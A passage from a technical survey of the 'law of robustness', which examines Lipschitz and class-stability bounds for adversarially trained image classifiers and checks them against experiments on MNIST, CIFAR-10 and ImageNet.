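| 1,000 | 0.94 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 | 16 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.98 | 160 |

The bound with ρ = 0 is stronger in every row, and this holds in general because a positive ρ only lowers the left side of the inequality. The dependence on ρ is a weakness of the proof and is not evidence of how small L can be.

The term √(r/n) does not change the order either. Squared errors are at most 4 when labels and outputs lie between −1 and 1, so r never needs to exceed 16 and √(r/n) is at most 4/√n. For d ≥ 3, n^(−1/d) shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. The term √(r/n) can be the larger of the two only if

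n < 4^(2d/(d − 2))

which is 4,096 for d = 3, 256 for d = 4 and close to 16 for large d. Even below these sizes it exceeds n^(−1/d) by less than a factor of 4.

When the labels are noisy, r cannot tend to zero either. The robust generalisation error is at least σ², so the average of the squared loss is at least σ⁴. No function therefore satisfies the condition for r below σ⁴, and r stays between two constants. Restricting the class to functions with low robust error removes some functions but does not change the n^(−1/d) term.

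Only the lower bound on the gap and the known order n^(1/d) remain. For photographs, even that order is uninformative unless the effective dimension is small, because n^(−1/d) is otherwise close to 1. The lower bound on L is positive only if ε exceeds C · n^(−1/d), but ε cannot exceed 1, and the covering argument alone contributes a factor of about 17 to C.

More and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also differs from practice. It covers only squared error, and they suggest extending it to cross-entropy. They report no experiments. The number of parameters p does not appear in the theorem because the argument covers all Lipschitz functions rather than those of a particular network.

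### Upper bounds on the gap

The use of Rademacher complexity for robust generalisation goes back to Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*. If the loss lies between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function in a class satisfies

robust generalisation gap ≤ 2B · (complexity of the robust loss) + 3B · √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

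For linear classifiers they worked out how much an attack adds to the complexity. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of ρ can lower the score y⟨w, x⟩ by ρ · ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is also the classifier's Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm. If the Euclidean length of w is at most W, the sum can be as large as W√d, and the attack adds at most

ρ · W√d / √n

to the complexity. The complexity under attack is also at least a constant times this amount and never smaller than the complexity without an attacker. In other words, the attack adds about ρ times the largest Lipschitz constant in the class, divided by √n.

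If the class limits ‖w‖₁ directly, the factor √d disappears. Yin and colleagues therefore suggested penalising the absolute values of the weights, and their experiments indicated that this could reduce robust generalisation error. Such a penalty is not a general solution, since Rice and colleagues got better results from early stopping.

For ReLU networks in which the product of the layers' norms may be as large as B₀, Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the complexity under ℓ∞ attacks:

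complexity ≥ c · B₀ · ( ‖X‖/n + ρ√(d/n) )

Here ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel values in the training set, and c is a constant. The paper emphasises the factor √d in the second term, since bounds for clean error depend on the dimension only through a logarithm and ‖X‖. But for images, ‖X‖ also contains a factor of √d. If the root mean square of the pixel values is q, the first term equals q√(d/n), and the ratio of the second to the first is ρ/q. With q = 0.5 and ρ = 8/255, the second (attack) term is only about 6% as large as the first (clean) term.

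That is far too little to explain the gap of about 49 percentage points on CIFAR-10 that motivated the work. The bound also concerns the most complex behaviour possible within the class, and training may select a function that generalises much better or worse than this complexity suggests.

In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) study the lowest robust risk that any classifier could reach and how its estimate from n examples fluctuates. They rewrite the contest between classifier and attacker as a problem of optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another most efficiently, and derive central limit theorems and bounds on the generalisation error. Because the results describe the best possible classifier for the data rather than a class of networks, they don't involve the number of parameters or the Lipschitz constant of a trained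 network.

The number of parameters can be added to the inequality of More and colleagues if the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Suppose that two networks' outputs differ by at most η at every input the attacker can reach. Their highest outputs within radius ρ of any point then also differ by at most η, and so do their lowest. The net that Bubeck and Sellke laid over the parameters therefore covers f⁺ and f⁻ as well as f. Since f⁺ and f⁻ have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, isoperimetry applies to them too. Up to constants and logarithms, this gives

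σ² − (√R̂ + Lρ)² ≤ robust generalisation gap ≤ max( L√(p/(nd)), 1/√n )

for all networks with p parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most L. At ρ = 0, the two ends of this chain yield the law of robustness again, with L at least of order ε√(nd/p). The right side does not depend on ρ. A low robust training error thus guarantees a low robust generalisation error if n is large and L is well below √(nd/p).

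For the CIFAR-sized network with 11 million parameters, √(p/(nd)) is 0.27. Going from f to the robust loss and from complexity to the generalisation gap multiplies this by 16. Even at L = 1, the upper bound is therefore about 4.3 before any further constants, which is more than the maximum squared error of 4 for labels and outputs in [−1, 1].

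## Laws that use distance to the decision boundary instead

Robust test error depends on how far inputs lie from the decision boundary. The Lipschitz constant L is a poor guide to this distance, partly because rescaling the network's scores changes L without changing any prediction. Bubeck and Sellke asked which other notions of smoothness involve a trade-off with network size. They point out that the Barron norm, which measures smoothness in two-layer networks through the size of their weights, does not, because one network can be optimal in both smoothness and size. Distance to the boundary does involve a trade-off with network size, and three groups have proved versions of it.

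### Fitting every labelling robustly

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) measures the size of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane, for example, have a VC dimension of 3 because they can split three points in all eight ways but cannot do this for any four points.

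Gao and colleagues proved that a class of classifiers must have VC dimension at least of order nd to robustly fit any n inputs that are more than 2ρ apart in the ℓ2 norm, with any labels of +1 or −1. Here d is the input dimension, and a robust fit assigns the right label throughout the ball of radius ρ around each input. If only the inputs themselves must be labelled correctly, a four-layer network with about n parameters is enough, and the class of such networks has VC dimension at most of order n log n.

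The proof places n/2 clusters far apart. Each cluster has d points, one along each axis at a tiny distance from the centre. Whatever labels these points have, a plane through the centre separates the positive points from the negative ones. A ball of radius ρ fits on each side of the plane and contains all the points on that side, because a ball's surface is almost flat at such a small scale. This gives n non-overlapping balls. By assumption, some classifier in the class assigns the required label throughout every ball, so it labels all nd/2 points correctly.

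The argument uses only the labels inside the balls, so the scale of the scores and the slope between the balls don't matter, and no Lipschitz constant appears. The condition amounts to zero robust training error. Bubeck and Sellke regard the theorem as a restricted version of their law for the case where L is constant.

However, the class must be able to fit every labelling of every well-separated set, whereas a trained network has to fit only one labelled set. If a plane separates the two classes by a wide gap, a linear classifier with d + 1 parameters can fit them robustly. The theorem also doesn't cover new inputs. Gao and colleagues note that extra capacity appears to help robust training much more than robust generalisation.

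A large VC dimension does not always require many parameters. For networks of fixed depth, the VC dimension grows about as fast as the number of parameters p, so the theorem requires about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors. For deep ReLU networks, the VC dimension can grow like p², so the theorem requires only about √(nd) parameters, or about 12,400 for CIFAR-10.

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, examined how the requirement depends on the radius. Let κ be the perturbation radius divided by half the smallest distance between inputs with different labels, so that the balls touch at κ = 1. They proved that the VC dimension must be at least of order

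n / (1 − κ²), for κ up to √(1 − 1/d)

This reaches nd only when the balls almost touch, at κ ≈ 0.9998 for d = 3,072. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 give κ = 0.29 at the usual radius, where the expression is just 1.09n. (Those distances are in the ℓ∞ norm, so the figure is only an illustration.)

Kim and colleagues also found a data set for which the first hidden layer needs at least κ² · min(n − 1, d) units. In the simplest case, the origin has one label and the d standard unit vectors have the other. The output of a first layer with m units does not change along at least d − m dimensions, and some unit vector always lies within √(m/d) of the space these dimensions span. If √(m/d) is less than κ, the layer maps a point near the origin and a point near that unit vector to the same values, so m must be at least κ²d, or about 260 units for κ = 0.29 and d = 3,072.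 When κ is below 1/(5n√d), robustness requires no extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors, but for CIFAR-10 this means a κ of less than one ten-millionth.

### Class stability

*The Price of Robustness* uses the distribution of inputs instead of a worst-case data set. For a classifier f with labels +1 and −1, let h(x) be the ℓ2 distance from x to the nearest input with a different predicted label. The class stability is the average of this distance:

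S(f) = E[ h(x) ]

In the earlier example of a clipped line with slope k, the inputs are uniform on 0.2 ≤ |x| ≤ 1 and the boundary is at zero. The class stability is 0.6 for every k, even though L = k can be arbitrarily large.

The main theorem concerns a finite class of N classifiers, each with a class stability above S. Write p for log N, which again stands in for the number of parameters. If the inputs satisfy isoperimetry with constant c, p is at least n and some mild regularity conditions hold, the Rademacher complexity of the class is at most

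K · max( 1/√n, (1/S) · √(cp/(nd)), 2 exp(−dS²/(8c)) )

where K is an unspecified constant. Up to a small statistical term, this also limits how far the clean error rate on new examples can exceed the training error rate.

The proof replaces the jump at the boundary with a ramp. The signed distance to the boundary, s(x), has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a ramp that rises from −1 to 1 as s goes from −S/2 to S/2 has a Lipschitz constant of 2/S. Bubeck and Sellke's bound on the complexity then applies to the ramp. The ramp differs from the classifier only at inputs within S/2 of the boundary. Since the average distance is at least S, isoperimetry limits the share of such inputs to the last term in the maximum.

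A law of robustness follows. Let R* be the lowest error rate on new examples of any classifier in the class. If annotators enter one label in ten wrongly at random, R* is at least 0.1. For large enough n, with high probability every classifier whose training error rate is at most R* − ε satisfies

S(f) < max( (3K/ε) · √(cp/(nd)), √( (8c/d) · log(6K/ε) ) )

A classifier that fits too well has class stability of at most order √(p/(nd)). This bound is only about 1/√d when p ≈ n, and constant class stability requires p ≈ nd. Unlike Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, this one measures error by the number of misclassifications, as the experiments do.

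The restriction to finite classes matters less than the constants in the bound. A computer that stores each weight in 32 bits can represent at most 2^(32p) networks with p weights. The logarithm of this number is about 22p, which weakens the bound by a factor of 4.7. Even without this factor, the bound is 8.0 for the CIFAR-sized network with 11 million parameters, inputs of length about 1, ε = 0.1 and K = c = 1. This is larger than the distance between any two such inputs, which is at most 2.

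### Where the law adds information

When inputs come from a single isoperimetric distribution, isoperimetry alone limits the class stability of most classifiers. The signed distance s(x) is within order √(c/d) of its mean on almost all inputs. If both labels are common, s is positive on many inputs and negative on many others, so its mean must be close to zero. The average distance to the boundary is then at most of order √(c/d), whatever the classifier's size or training error. With c = 1 and d = 3,072, a classifier that gives each label to at least a tenth of the inputs has a class stability of at most about 0.09. Because the theorem assumes p ≥ n, its bound is never of a smaller order than √(c/d).

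The law is informative when a classifier gives almost all inputs from one distribution the same label. Suppose every input in a cluster should have the label +1, but annotators entered −1 for a tenth of them. A classifier can fit these mistakes by predicting −1 in a small ball around each mislabelled training input. In high dimensions, new inputs lie far from all the balls, so the class stability can be constant. Storing the centres takes about nd/10 parameters, and by the law, a much smaller class of classifiers could not fit the mistakes with constant stability. Photographs with occasional annotation errors may resemble several such clusters, and according to *The Price of Robustness* the theory extends to mixtures.

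### The ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant

For infinite classes, Bubeck and Sellke's net over the parameters is not enough, because a small change in the parameters can change every label that a classifier predicts. *The Price of Robustness* gives the example

f(x) = sign( w · tanh(x) ), with w between −1 and 1

The scores at w = 0.001 and w = −0.001 differ by at most 0.002, but the predicted labels are opposite everywhere except at zero. Class stability does not measure this reversal, because both classifiers have the same boundary point and so the same average distance to it.

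The law for infinite classes therefore uses the score g(x) whose sign is the prediction. It replaces class stability with the ratio

E|g(x)| / L(g)

which the paper calls normalised co-stability. By the argument behind the margin certificate, |g(x)|/L(g) never exceeds the distance from x to the boundary, so the ratio never exceeds the class stability. For a classifier that fits too well, the ratio is again at most of order √(p/(nd)), up to logarithms.

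In the tanh example, w cancels and the ratio is the same for both classifiers, so the ratio alone does not prevent the labels from flipping. The proof also needs a minimum for the average score E|g(x)| across the class, and a net that is fine compared with this minimum. The minimum can be small because the bound depends only logarithmically on the net's spacing. The published corollary omits the condition and allows a net of any spacing, which cannot be right because a very coarse net would remove p from the bound.

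The ratio is unaffected by rescaling, but it still contains L, a maximum over all inputs. For the clipped line, the ratio is 1/k, which is 0.1 for k = 10 and 0.001 for k = 1,000, while the class stability remains 0.6. An upper bound on the ratio therefore does not limit class stability, since the ratio may be small only because the network is steep somewhere far from the data.

### Experiments with wider networks

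*The Price of Robustness* tests these ideas on fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also tests convolutional networks with widths up to 1,024 on CIFAR-10. None of the networks was adversarially trained, and each was trained until it classified at least 99% of its training images correctly.

They estimated class stability by attacking test images at ℓ2 radii from 0.01 to 2.0 and averaging the smallest successful perturbation. If every attack failed, they recorded a distance of 2.0. To calculate the ratio, they used an upper bound on L from ECLipsE. Class stability generally rose with width and then levelled off. For the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the ratio followed the same pattern, and both tracked test accuracy much better than the norms of the weights did. These networks were poor classifiers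 by current standards, with a test accuracy of only about 50%.

Eight-layer networks on MNIST were an exception because their class stability at first fell with width. The narrow networks had needed up to seven epochs to reach 99%, while the widest needed only two, and longer training tends to increase margins. When all the networks trained for seven epochs, class stability rose with width throughout. This supports the researchers' explanation but also shows that training time can affect class stability as much as size does. On artificial Gaussian data with large variance, class stability no longer rose steadily with width and fell in the widest networks.

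The distance estimates can be too large, because an attack may miss a closer boundary, or too small for the most stable images, because of the cap of 2.0. Attacks failed mainly on the largest networks, so both errors could distort the trend with width. The paper also reports a rise for MNIST networks whose units output only 0 or 1. Gradient-based attacks are less reliable on these networks because the derivative of such units is zero almost everywhere.

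A rise in class stability with width is consistent with the law but not a strong test of it, because class stability could also stay constant below the theorem's upper bound without contradicting the theorem. Between the narrowest and the widest four-layer network on CIFAR-10, p grows from about 0.44 million to 19 million, so the order of that bound rises by a factor of 6.5.

### Class stability and robust test error

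Using class stability makes the law easier to compare with robustness experiments, because class stability is unaffected by rescaling the scores or by steep slopes in the scores that don't move the boundary. But it averages distances to the boundary whether or not the predictions are correct, while robust test error is the share of inputs that are misclassified or lie within a fixed radius of the boundary.

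The two can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose the input is either 0 (label −1) or 2.2 (label +1), with equal probability. Classifier A predicts −1 below 0.2 and +1 above. Classifier B predicts +1 between 0.6 and 2.8 and −1 elsewhere. Both classify the two inputs correctly.

| | Distance from 0 to the boundary | Distance from 2.2 to the boundary | Class stability | Robust error at radius 0.5 |
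|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 50% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0% |

A has the higher class stability because one input very far from the decision boundary outweighs one close to it. A classifier that always predicts +1 is wrong half the time, but its class stability is even higher because no perturbation changes its prediction.

A related measure, average certified radius, has caused this problem in practice. Randomised smoothing classifies an input by a majority vote over noisy copies of it and certifies a radius that depends on how clear the majority is. Researchers often compare such classifiers by the average of this radius, counting misclassified inputs as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a classifier that always predicts the same class can have an arbitrarily large average, given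 enough noisy copies. In the usual set-up, raising the correct class's share of the vote from 99% to 99.9% on an easy input adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 76% on a hard one. On CIFAR-10, training methods with a higher average did worse on hard images than simple training with noise. Sun and colleagues then achieved the highest average yet on that data set by concentrating on easy images.

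Isoperimetry limits such disagreements. If the class stability is S, the share of inputs within S/2 of the boundary is at most 2 exp(−dS²/(8c)), so for any radius up to S/2

robust generalisation error ≤ clean generalisation error + 2 exp(−dS²/(8c))

With S = 0.2, d = 3,072 and c = 1, the last term is below one in a million. This holds only within a single isoperimetric distribution. In a mixture, each cluster can have its own typical distance, and a cluster far from the boundary can mask one close to it, as in the two-point example. Slides for *The Price of Robustness* list the relation between class stability and robust generalisation error as future work.

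The reverse inference, which fails for L, works for class stability. If the robust error at radius ρ is r, a share 1 − r of the inputs lies at least ρ from the boundary, so

S(f) ≥ (1 − r) · ρ

This also holds for an ℓ∞ radius, because a perturbation of ℓ2 length ρ changes no pixel by more than ρ. A low robust error therefore implies a minimum class stability, and for a network that fits below R*, the law then gives a minimum size.

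At the usual radii, though, that minimum is tiny. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Chiron and colleagues was 61.88% accurate under attack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. If no stronger attack lowers this figure, the network's class stability is at least 0.31, or 0.0056 after rescaling the image cube to diameter 1. If we ignore ε and the constants, the law requires p to be at least 0.0056² · nd, or about 4,800 parameters. The theorem already assumes at least 50,000 parameters, and the network has about 11 million.

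## What experiments on model size can and cannot show about the law

Larger networks usually have a lower robust test error after adversarial training, and Bubeck and Sellke see their law as a theoretical basis for this observation. However, the numerical agreement is loose. The network size the law predicts for MNIST varies by a factor of more than ten thousand depending on the assumed dimension and noise level. Adding training data also lowers robust test error in networks of a fixed size, although under the law, more data should require more parameters.

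### The MNIST comparison

Mądry and colleagues started with a small convolutional network for MNIST, with two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They doubled all three numbers four times, to 32, 64 and 1,024. Most of the weights feed the fully connected layer, so each doubling roughly quadruples the number of parameters p. They trained every size on unperturbed images, on images from a one-step attack, and on images from PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3.

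Bubeck and Sellke observe from the resulting plot that, with PGD training, robust accuracy jumps from about 10% to about 90% near 200,000 parameters and reaches about 95% near 3 million. MNIST has n = 60,000 training images. For a Lipschitz constant L near 1, the law requires about nd parameters, or between 1 and 10 million if the effective dimension d is between 15 and 150. The older rule of thumb, one parameter per training example, gives tens of thousands. They conclude that the law comes much closer to the observed sizes, but call the discussion "highly speculative".

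The jump itself does not follow from the law. The lower bound √(nd/p) changes smoothly with p, and nothing special happens at p = nd:

| Size relative to the smallest network | Approximate p | √(nd/p) for nd = 1 million | √(nd/p) for nd = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,000 | 8.8 | 28 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 4.5 | 14 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 800,000 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 3,200,000 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

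Each step halves the bound. A sudden rise of 80 percentage points at one step therefore needs another explanation.

### Small networks that learned nothing

The robust accuracy of about 10% comes from the small networks that collapsed to a single class under PGD training. Mądry and colleagues found that the same networks classified accurately when trained on unperturbed images. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) likewise reports that MNIST networks with capacities 1, 2 and 3 collapse under ordinary adversarial training.

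Under the law, a network must have a large Lipschitz constant if its training error is below the noise level. The collapsed networks barely fit their training labels, and their training error is far above any plausible noise level. The law therefore does not constrain them, and they can be almost flat.

The law could still explain the collapse indirectly. If a small network cannot both be accurate and have a small Lipschitz constant, adversarial training may sacrifice accuracy. Mądry and colleagues give a similar explanation that does not involve label noise. They argue that a boundary must be more complicated to keep a whole square around each image on the correct side than to separate only the images, so it takes a larger network.

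The training objective can turn a gradual improvement of this kind into a jump. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 for every input has a cross-entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.30, which no attack can raise. Suppose that the best robust loss a network can reach by distinguishing digits falls slowly with size, from 2.5 to 2.2. The constant output is the better solution until the network is large enough to bring this loss below 2.30, at which point robust accuracy may rise abruptly. Training may also stay stuck at the constant solution somewhat beyond that size. Neither mechanism involves the product nd, so the size at which the jump occurs is poor evidence for the role of nd.

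### Effective dimension

MNIST images have 784 pixels, which would put nd at 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke use a smaller effective dimension because handwritten digits occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. The estimates they cite include those in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021).

The method relies on distances between neighbouring images. If data fill m dimensions evenly, the number of points within distance r of an image grows like rᵐ. For large m, the nearest neighbours therefore lie at almost the same distance. Let T₁, T₂, …, T_k be the distances from one image to its k nearest neighbours. The estimate at that image is

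m ≈ 1 / ( average of ln(T_k/T_j) over j = 1, …, k − 1 )

If the three nearest neighbours are at distances 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10, the two logarithms are 0.095 and 0.047, and m is about 14. Pope and colleagues averaged the logarithms over the whole data set before inverting, and repeated the calculation for several values of k:

| Data set | Numbers per image | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
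| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

One check of the method used images from a generative network whose input has 128 random numbers, with only ten of them allowed to vary. The estimated dimension of these images was close to 10. The method still assumes that density is constant within small neighbourhoods, which nobody can verify for photographs.

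In another experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to tell two dog breeds apart on generated images. Raising the intrinsic dimension from 16 to 128 increased the number of training images needed for a given test error. Enlarging the images while keeping the intrinsic dimension at 128 had little effect on that number. This is a good reason to doubt that pixel counts matter for clean generalisation, but the experiment did not involve an attacker or measure L.

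Counting the directions in which data vary is also not enough, because the law needs isoperimetry. If data vary in 40 directions but extend much further along one of them, the position along that direction is a function with L = 1 that varies widely, so the data concentrate far less than isoperimetry with d = 40 would require. The neighbour method would still return about 40, because it uses only small distances. The count can also be too low. Bubeck and Sellke note that a sphere of radius r below 1 behaves as if it had the larger dimension d/r².

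### The noise level on MNIST

The noise level on MNIST is at most about 0.16%, lower than the couple of per cent that Bubeck and Sellke tentatively assume. A classifier's expected error can't be lower than the share of labels that are unpredictable from the image, so its test error gives an approximate upper limit on that share. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean test error of 1.2%, and its ordinarily trained counterpart 0.8%. The best published accuracy that Pope and colleagues list is 99.84%, which lowers the limit to about 0.16%.

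This matters because the full bound contains the factor ε/σ, which the rough comparison with MNIST omits. For a network that reproduces every label exactly, ε = σ², and a Lipschitz constant of L requires at least about

p ≈ σ² · nd / L²

parameters, up to constants and logarithms. Take the task of telling one digit from all others, with labels +1 and −1. If a share η of the labels is wrong at random, σ² = 4η(1 − η), which is 0.078 for 2% and 0.0064 for 0.16%. At L = 1 the required sizes are:

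| Dimension d | Factor σ² omitted | 2% wrong labels | 0.16% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600,000 | 47,000 | 3,800 |
| 150 | 9,000,000 | 710,000 | 58,000 |
| 784 | 47,000,000 | 3,700,000 | 300,000 |

The largest entry is about 12,000 times the smallest. Choosing L = 2 instead of 1 would divide every entry by four. A jump anywhere between 10,000 and 10 million parameters would have agreed with some reasonable choice, so the observed agreement is weak evidence for the law.

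The theorem's formal conditions are even harder to meet. If the inputs form k clusters and the theorem may fail with probability δ, it requires

nε² ≥ 10⁴ · k · ln(8k/δ)

With ten clusters, 2% wrong labels, an exact fit and δ = 0.05, the theorem needs about 120 million training images, so as stated it does not apply to MNIST. The constant 10⁴ is not optimised in the proof, so a version for smaller data sets may well hold.

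### Did the large networks fit the noise?

The law applies only to networks whose training error is below the noise level. Even if the noise level were known, a low robust test error would not show that a network meets this condition, because a network that stops fitting at the noise level can also generalise well. Mądry and colleagues plotted the loss on attacked training images, but this loss includes the effect of the attack, so it does not give the clean training error.

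Results from similar networks suggest that noise fitting is limited on MNIST. Schmidt and colleagues found a small robust generalisation gap there, and a network that had memorised many wrong labels under attack would probably show a larger one. But on CIFAR-10, adversarial training on the original 50,000 images can reach a robust training accuracy above 99%, which means the network reproduces nearly all its training labels, including wrong ones.

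The MNIST accuracies also depend on the attack. The largest network classified 93.2% of test images correctly under PGD with 40 steps, but only 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starts. This drop of about four points is nearly as large as the improvement from 90% to 95% as networks grew from 200,000 to 3 million parameters.

The comparison also assumes that a low robust test error implies a small L. This need not hold, because the clipped line has zero robust error at any large slope.

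### From the Euclidean norm to the maximum norm

Bubeck and Sellke proved their law for Euclidean distance, whereas the MNIST attacker can change every pixel by a fixed amount. Write L∞ for the Lipschitz constant when the ℓ∞ norm measures input changes, and L for the Euclidean constant as before. If an image consists of d numbers, the two are related by

L ≤ L∞ ≤ √d · L

Because L ≤ L∞, any lower bound on L is also a lower bound on L∞. This gives a simple law for the ℓ∞ norm, but the bound may be too weak by a factor of up to √d, which is 28 for MNIST and about 55 for CIFAR-10.

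Where a network falls in this range depends on how its gradient is spread over the pixel values. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 can move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74. If the gradient has the same size at every pixel value, the attacker can change the output of a linear function by 1.74L. If only one pixel value has a nonzero gradient, the change is at most 0.031L. Two networks with the same L can therefore differ 55-fold in their response to the same attack.

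Untrained networks are close to the upper end. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, studied networks with random Gaussian weights and no biases. They proved that for sufficiently wide networks with H hidden layers, L is of order √(d · ln(eH)) and L∞ is of order d√(ln(eH)), so L∞/L is of order √d. Adversarial training may change this ratio, because an ℓ∞ attack exploits the sum of the absolute gradient entries and training against the attack penalises that sum.

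Dirksen and colleagues describe the law for non-Euclidean norms as an open question. Husain and Balle partly answer it with an ℓ∞ version for networks with limited weights. Some evidence also suggests that robustness carries over from one norm to the other in practice. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained an ImageNet model only against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 4/255. Its robust accuracy was 71.0% against those attacks and 70.4% against Euclidean attacks of radius 2. This gives some support for comparing robust accuracy across the two norms, but it doesn't provide a way to convert between their Lipschitz constants.

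### The ImageNet prediction

Bubeck and Sellke applied the same reasoning to ImageNet. They took n = 14 million images with about 200,000 numbers each and guessed that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude smaller. This gives an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters for a robust model. Robustly trained networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

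The same paper cites an estimate of about 40 for the dimension of ImageNet but does not use it in this prediction. That value would make nd 14 million × 40 = 560 million, at least 18 times less than the paper predicted. The figure of 14 million images is also too high for the usual benchmark, ImageNet-1K. According to Wang and colleagues, ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million images, and the larger ImageNet-21K has about 13 million images.

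| Training images n | Dimension d | nd |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 2,000 (a hundredth of the pixel values) | 28 billion |
| 14 million | 40 | 560 million |
| 1.28 million (ImageNet-1K) | 40 | 51 million |
| 1.3 billion (DataComp-1B) | 40 | 52 billion |

The last row refers to a collection of captioned web images on which Wang and colleagues trained their largest model. The model has 1,013 million parameters, five times as many as the largest earlier models in their comparison. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet-1K was 71.0%, 11.4 points above the previous record, and its clean accuracy was 83.9%.

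Whether this model is large enough under the law depends on which row is used. It has 20 times as many parameters as the ImageNet-1K row requires, but only a fiftieth of the number required for its own training set. The earlier models, trained on ImageNet-1K, had between 87 and 198 million parameters, which is also more than the 51 million in the ImageNet-1K row. Their robust accuracy ranged from 48.9% to 59.6%. If 51 million is the right figure, a lack of parameters cannot explain why their accuracy was not higher. This does not contradict the law, because having enough parameters does not guarantee high robust accuracy.

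Experiments that change one factor at a time are more informative. On ImageNet-1K, going from the second-largest to the largest of three transformers raised robust accuracy under PGD only from 54.7% to 54.9%. When Wang and colleagues instead added ImageNet-21K to the second-largest transformer's training data, without training for longer, its robust accuracy rose to 56.1%. The addition increased n about tenfold, so √(nd/p) rose by a factor of about three. If the transformer had fitted noise and had the smallest Lipschitz constant the law allows, both with and without the extra data, that constant would have been about three times as large with the extra data. The higher robust accuracy suggests that at least one of these conditions fails, or that the Lipschitz constant matters less than the additional data.

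### Width and perturbation stability

*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) separated two reasons why a network may fail under attack. The network may misclassify the unperturbed input, which clean accuracy measures, or a perturbation may change its prediction. To measure the second, the paper introduced perturbation stability, the share of inputs on which no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. The prediction doesn't have to be correct, so a network that always predicts "cat" has a perturbation stability of 100%.

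One experiment compared 34-layer wide ResNets of different widths, trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. With the penalty weight β at its commonly used value of 6, a network ten times as wide as the smallest had higher clean accuracy (84.9% against 76.3%) and higher robust accuracy (54.2% against 47.8%), but lower perturbation stability (67.3% against 69.3%). The gain in robust accuracy therefore came from better classification, not from greater resistance to perturbations.

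Wider networks also benefited from a larger β. At the best value for each width, the results under PGD were:

| Relative width | Best β | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

Perturbation stability is almost identical in the three rows, while clean accuracy rises by more than eight points. This resembles the law's trade-off, in which a larger network can fit the data better at the same Lipschitz constant. The resemblance is only qualitative, because clean accuracy on test images is not training error and perturbation stability is not a Lipschitz constant. A larger network might also fit the true pattern better, with no noise involved.

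To explain the lower stability at a fixed β, Wu and colleagues estimated local Lipschitz constants during training as the largest gradient of the loss over the ten steps of each attack. Wider networks had larger estimates. They also proved that, near its random initial weights, a network of width m and depth H has a loss gradient of at most order √(mH). They infer that the local Lipschitz constant grows like the square root of the width, but an upper bound cannot show that it grows. In the random networks of Dirksen and colleagues, the Lipschitz constant stops depending on the width once the network is wide enough.

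The measurements are consistent with the law, which sets a minimum for L and allows wide networks to be steep. However, they undermine the inference from robust accuracy to steepness, because at β = 6 the widest network had both a larger local Lipschitz constant and a higher robust accuracy than the narrowest one. Gupta and colleagues found that larger networks were less steep in two of their three families of networks, none of which was adversarially trained. The effect of size on steepness therefore seems to depend on the training method.

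### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effects of network size and data together. They trained eight wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven versions of generative models that differed in quality. The researchers then fitted the test loss, a mixture of clean and robust loss, with the formula

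loss = A/pᵃ + B/nᵇ + E

The constants A, B, a and b describe how fast the loss falls with more parameters and more images. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. In the full formula, B and E depend on image quality.

The best number of parameters p grows as the 0.48th power of the available computation, and the best number of images n as the 0.52nd power, so the two should increase at almost the same rate. The law of robustness similarly requires p to grow in proportion to n if L and d stay fixed. But as Bartoldson and colleagues point out, language models trained without any attacker follow the same rule. This pattern of growth therefore cannot count as evidence for a law about robustness.

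The two formulas differ in the effect of data. In the fitted formula, more images always lower the loss. In the law, more images at a fixed p raise the minimum steepness of any network that fits the noise. Two series of CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, trained with different numbers of artificial images, illustrate the effect:

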